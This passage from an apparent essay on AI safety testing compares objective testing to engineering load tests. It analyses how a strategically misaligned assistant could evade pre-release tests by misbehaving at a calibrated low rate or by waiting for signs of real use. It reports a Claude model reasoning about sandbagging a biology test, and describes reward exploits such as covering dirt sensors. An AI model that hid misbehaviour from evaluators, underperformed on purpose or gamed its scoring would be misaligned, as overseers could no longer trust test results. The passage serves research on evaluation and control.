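Every wing breaks under some load, and engineers accept this because they can set a sensible limit on the load in service. The omnipotence test is a poor pass mark for a similar reason. Probably every objective that anyone can write today would fail it, so it can't help a developer choose between two of them. It is still useful for finding exploits because it takes little effort, and it would have exposed the flaws in both the compression objective and the cleaning robot's single sensor.

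### Whether failures will appear early

Designers of wings and bridges can also learn from mistakes, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI developers would have to get a superintelligent system right without retries. Developers could experiment on weaker systems that can't do much harm, though the lessons would have to hold for a system strong enough to stop anyone from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which no mechanic can reach after takeoff.

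Others expect serious failures to appear early, in systems weak enough for developers to correct. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated the subject with Yudkowsky for years, once said that most of their disagreement came from this kind of expectation. He thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that improvised safety measures would work until early AI systems had transformed the situation. He compared an AI that deceives its makers to a computer that starts recording its owner's keystrokes after opening a malicious file. Carelessly written software allows this, but careful programmers should be able to prevent it.

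A third participant in the same discussion argued that showing that most possible AI designs are dangerous does not show that the ones people build will be. Most of the bridges someone could draw would fall down, the participant said, but newly finished bridges reliably stand. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison assumes someone can at least sketch a bridge that stays up, and that nobody can yet do this for AI. Another participant pointed out that bridges did fall down quite often for thousands of years.

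The history seems to support part of each position. New bridges are a safe bet because engineers learned from many collapses, each of which left most of the world unharmed. AI developers are also collecting a record of failures, and the hundreds of repairs during the training of Avalon-M1 show that many exploits appear early. That record would be a good guide to later failures if they resembled earlier ones.

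A new system's failures might closely resemble its predecessor's and still leave a serious problem. Suppose the new system could use 100 exploits, and developers had already repaired 90 of them after the predecessor revealed them. The repairs would prevent 90 percent of failures under a load that strikes at random. They may prevent none if an optimizer can find the remaining ten, because it needs only one exploit that scores higher than honest work. People who expect gradual failures must therefore assume that the last few exploits will be hard to find, or that the damage from them will be small enough to repair. Zeng and colleagues' experiment offers limited support for the first assumption, since the stronger model still cheated in most attempts after a weaker one had guided the repairs.

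It also matters whether warnings come gradually. Some of Pan and colleagues' agents changed their behavior abruptly once they became capable enough, which counts against relying on a slow rise in cheating as a warning. Those agents ran in small simulations, where a sudden change did no harm and researchers could study it. Whether that remains true depends on what developers allow their systems to do.

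### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested or that it behaved better because of it. But at that rate, a tester can't assume that good behavior would continue outside the test. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of evaluation as their perplexity falls.

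An AI system can behave differently in tests than in use without deliberate deception. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, describe researchers who evolved digital organisms and tried to keep their reproduction rate low by checking it in certain test episodes and removing the fast reproducers. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly at all other times. Training an AI system to pass a test it can recognize could select for the same pattern.

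Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study what happens if a system does act strategically. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it never produces insecure code in them, releases it for 10,000 uses. The company initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it would gain from writing insecure code after release.

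A simple argument for safety depends on misbehavior occurring at a fixed rate. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in 1 percent of all tasks, its chance of passing a 1,000-task test would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a pass would be excellent evidence of safety.

Suppose the assistant acts to maximize the amount of insecure code it produces after release, but can't distinguish tests from real use, so it has to misbehave with the same probability, p, in both. The expected amount is the chance of passing multiplied by the expected number of later misdeeds, (1 − p)^1,000 × 10,000p, which is greatest when p is 1 in 1,001. Such an assistant passes 37 percent of the time. After a pass, the company should still put the chance of misalignment at about 27 percent. But even a misaligned assistant that passed would misbehave only about ten times in 10,000 uses, because a higher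 rate would make it too likely to be caught in testing.

An assistant that sometimes recognizes real use can do much better. The third row of the table covers the case in which 1 percent of real tasks contain a clue that could never appear in a test.

| A misaligned assistant that... | Chance of passing | Insecure outputs in 10,000 uses after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks | 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
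| Acts strategically but can't recognize tests | 37% | 10 |
| Recognizes 1% of real tasks and waits for them | 100% | 100 |
| Always recognizes tests | 100% | 10,000 |

In the last two rows, a million more tests would make no difference. In the second row, running 10,000 tests instead of 1,000 would leave the chance of passing at 37 percent, but would cut the expected misdeeds from ten to one.

These results depend heavily on the assistant's assumed preferences. The second row is for an assistant that gains nothing from behaving well after release. If good behavior were worth even a thousandth as much to it as misbehavior, its best choice under the same formula would be never to misbehave. Kovařík and colleagues present their models as illustrations and warn against treating results about a model as results about reality, but they do establish that adding tests helps only under certain assumptions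 about what a system can recognize.

Overstress tests are especially prone to this problem. To put a model under heavy pressure, testers often invent unusual situations, such as a threat to replace it or an answer file left in plain view, and more extreme situations may be easier for the model to recognize as tests. Doubling the load on an aircraft wing doesn't carry this risk, because a wing can't recognize a test.

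The problem is smaller when a model serves as the load instead of the test item. A developer can openly tell the model to find exploits in a scoring rule, so it has no reason to behave honestly just to hide that it can cheat. It might still underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce reasoning in which Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on a biology test because a high score would have prevented its release. The model then suspected that the test was really measuring its honesty, and answered correctly. Developers can detect some sandbagging by planting exploits, if the model can't tell which exploits they know about.

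### Derating an optimizer

A developer can restore one of the missing conditions by using a weaker search in service than in the test. Engineers do the equivalent when they derate a part, which means running it below the stress it can withstand. For insulation that follows the inverse power law with an exponent of 9, halving the voltage would multiply its life by about 500. An AI developer could test an objective with the strongest available model and then deploy a weaker one, give the deployed system fewer tools, stop its training early, or limit how many plans it compares.

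The last of these is the easiest to work out. Suppose again that 10 plans in a million are exploits and outscore all the others. For each task, the system draws some plans at random and carries out the highest-scoring one.

| Plans compared per task | Average position of the best one | Tasks that end in an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Top 9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | Top 0.1% | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | Top 0.001% | 63 in 100 |

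A developer who had tested with 100,000 plans and deployed with 10 would have good reason to expect few exploits, even without having identified them all. The middle column shows the drawback, which is that the system would usually settle for a mediocre plan. About 1,000 exploits would also get through in 10 million tasks, so a limit like this suits work in which a single exploit does little damage.

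The limit works here because every reduction in search makes an exploit less likely. Replacing the model with a weaker one doesn't always have this effect. With 20 dirt sensors, the cleaning robot could earn 2,000 points in an hour by covering them all, or 4,000 by cleaning. A clumsier robot that earned 1,500 points by cleaning would earn more by covering the sensors, if it could still find and carry out that plan. A developer who derates by using a weaker model should therefore test that model as well as the stronger one.

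The test must also include every action and all the information available to the deployed system. A weak model with access to the power cable may be more dangerous than a strong one without it. A limit on only one part of the search can shift effort to the other parts, as Kaplan fears a limit on pretraining would. The developer would have to state the limit for the whole system, including the model, its training, its tools and the number of attempts it may make.

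Derating can't remove the risk of creating the strongest model. Before developers can use that model as a test load, they must train it on some objective, and they have no stronger model to test that objective with. Keeping the model isolated and letting it work only on copies of scoring rules is much safer than releasing it, but the isolation has to hold against the most capable system they have.

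Finally, the developer gives up whatever the strongest model could do that the deployed one doesn't. Competitors who accept less margin would have a better product. Larsen and colleagues describe a related drawback of limiting capability, which they call overhang. While a limit is in force, companies keep discovering better training methods that they can't fully use. If someone later breaks or relaxes the limit, capability could jump to nearly where it would have been without the limit, leaving little time to test at the levels in between. Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit because it gains time. A company that derates its products builds up a similar gap, but it can avoid a jump by raising the limit in small steps and repeating its tests at each one.
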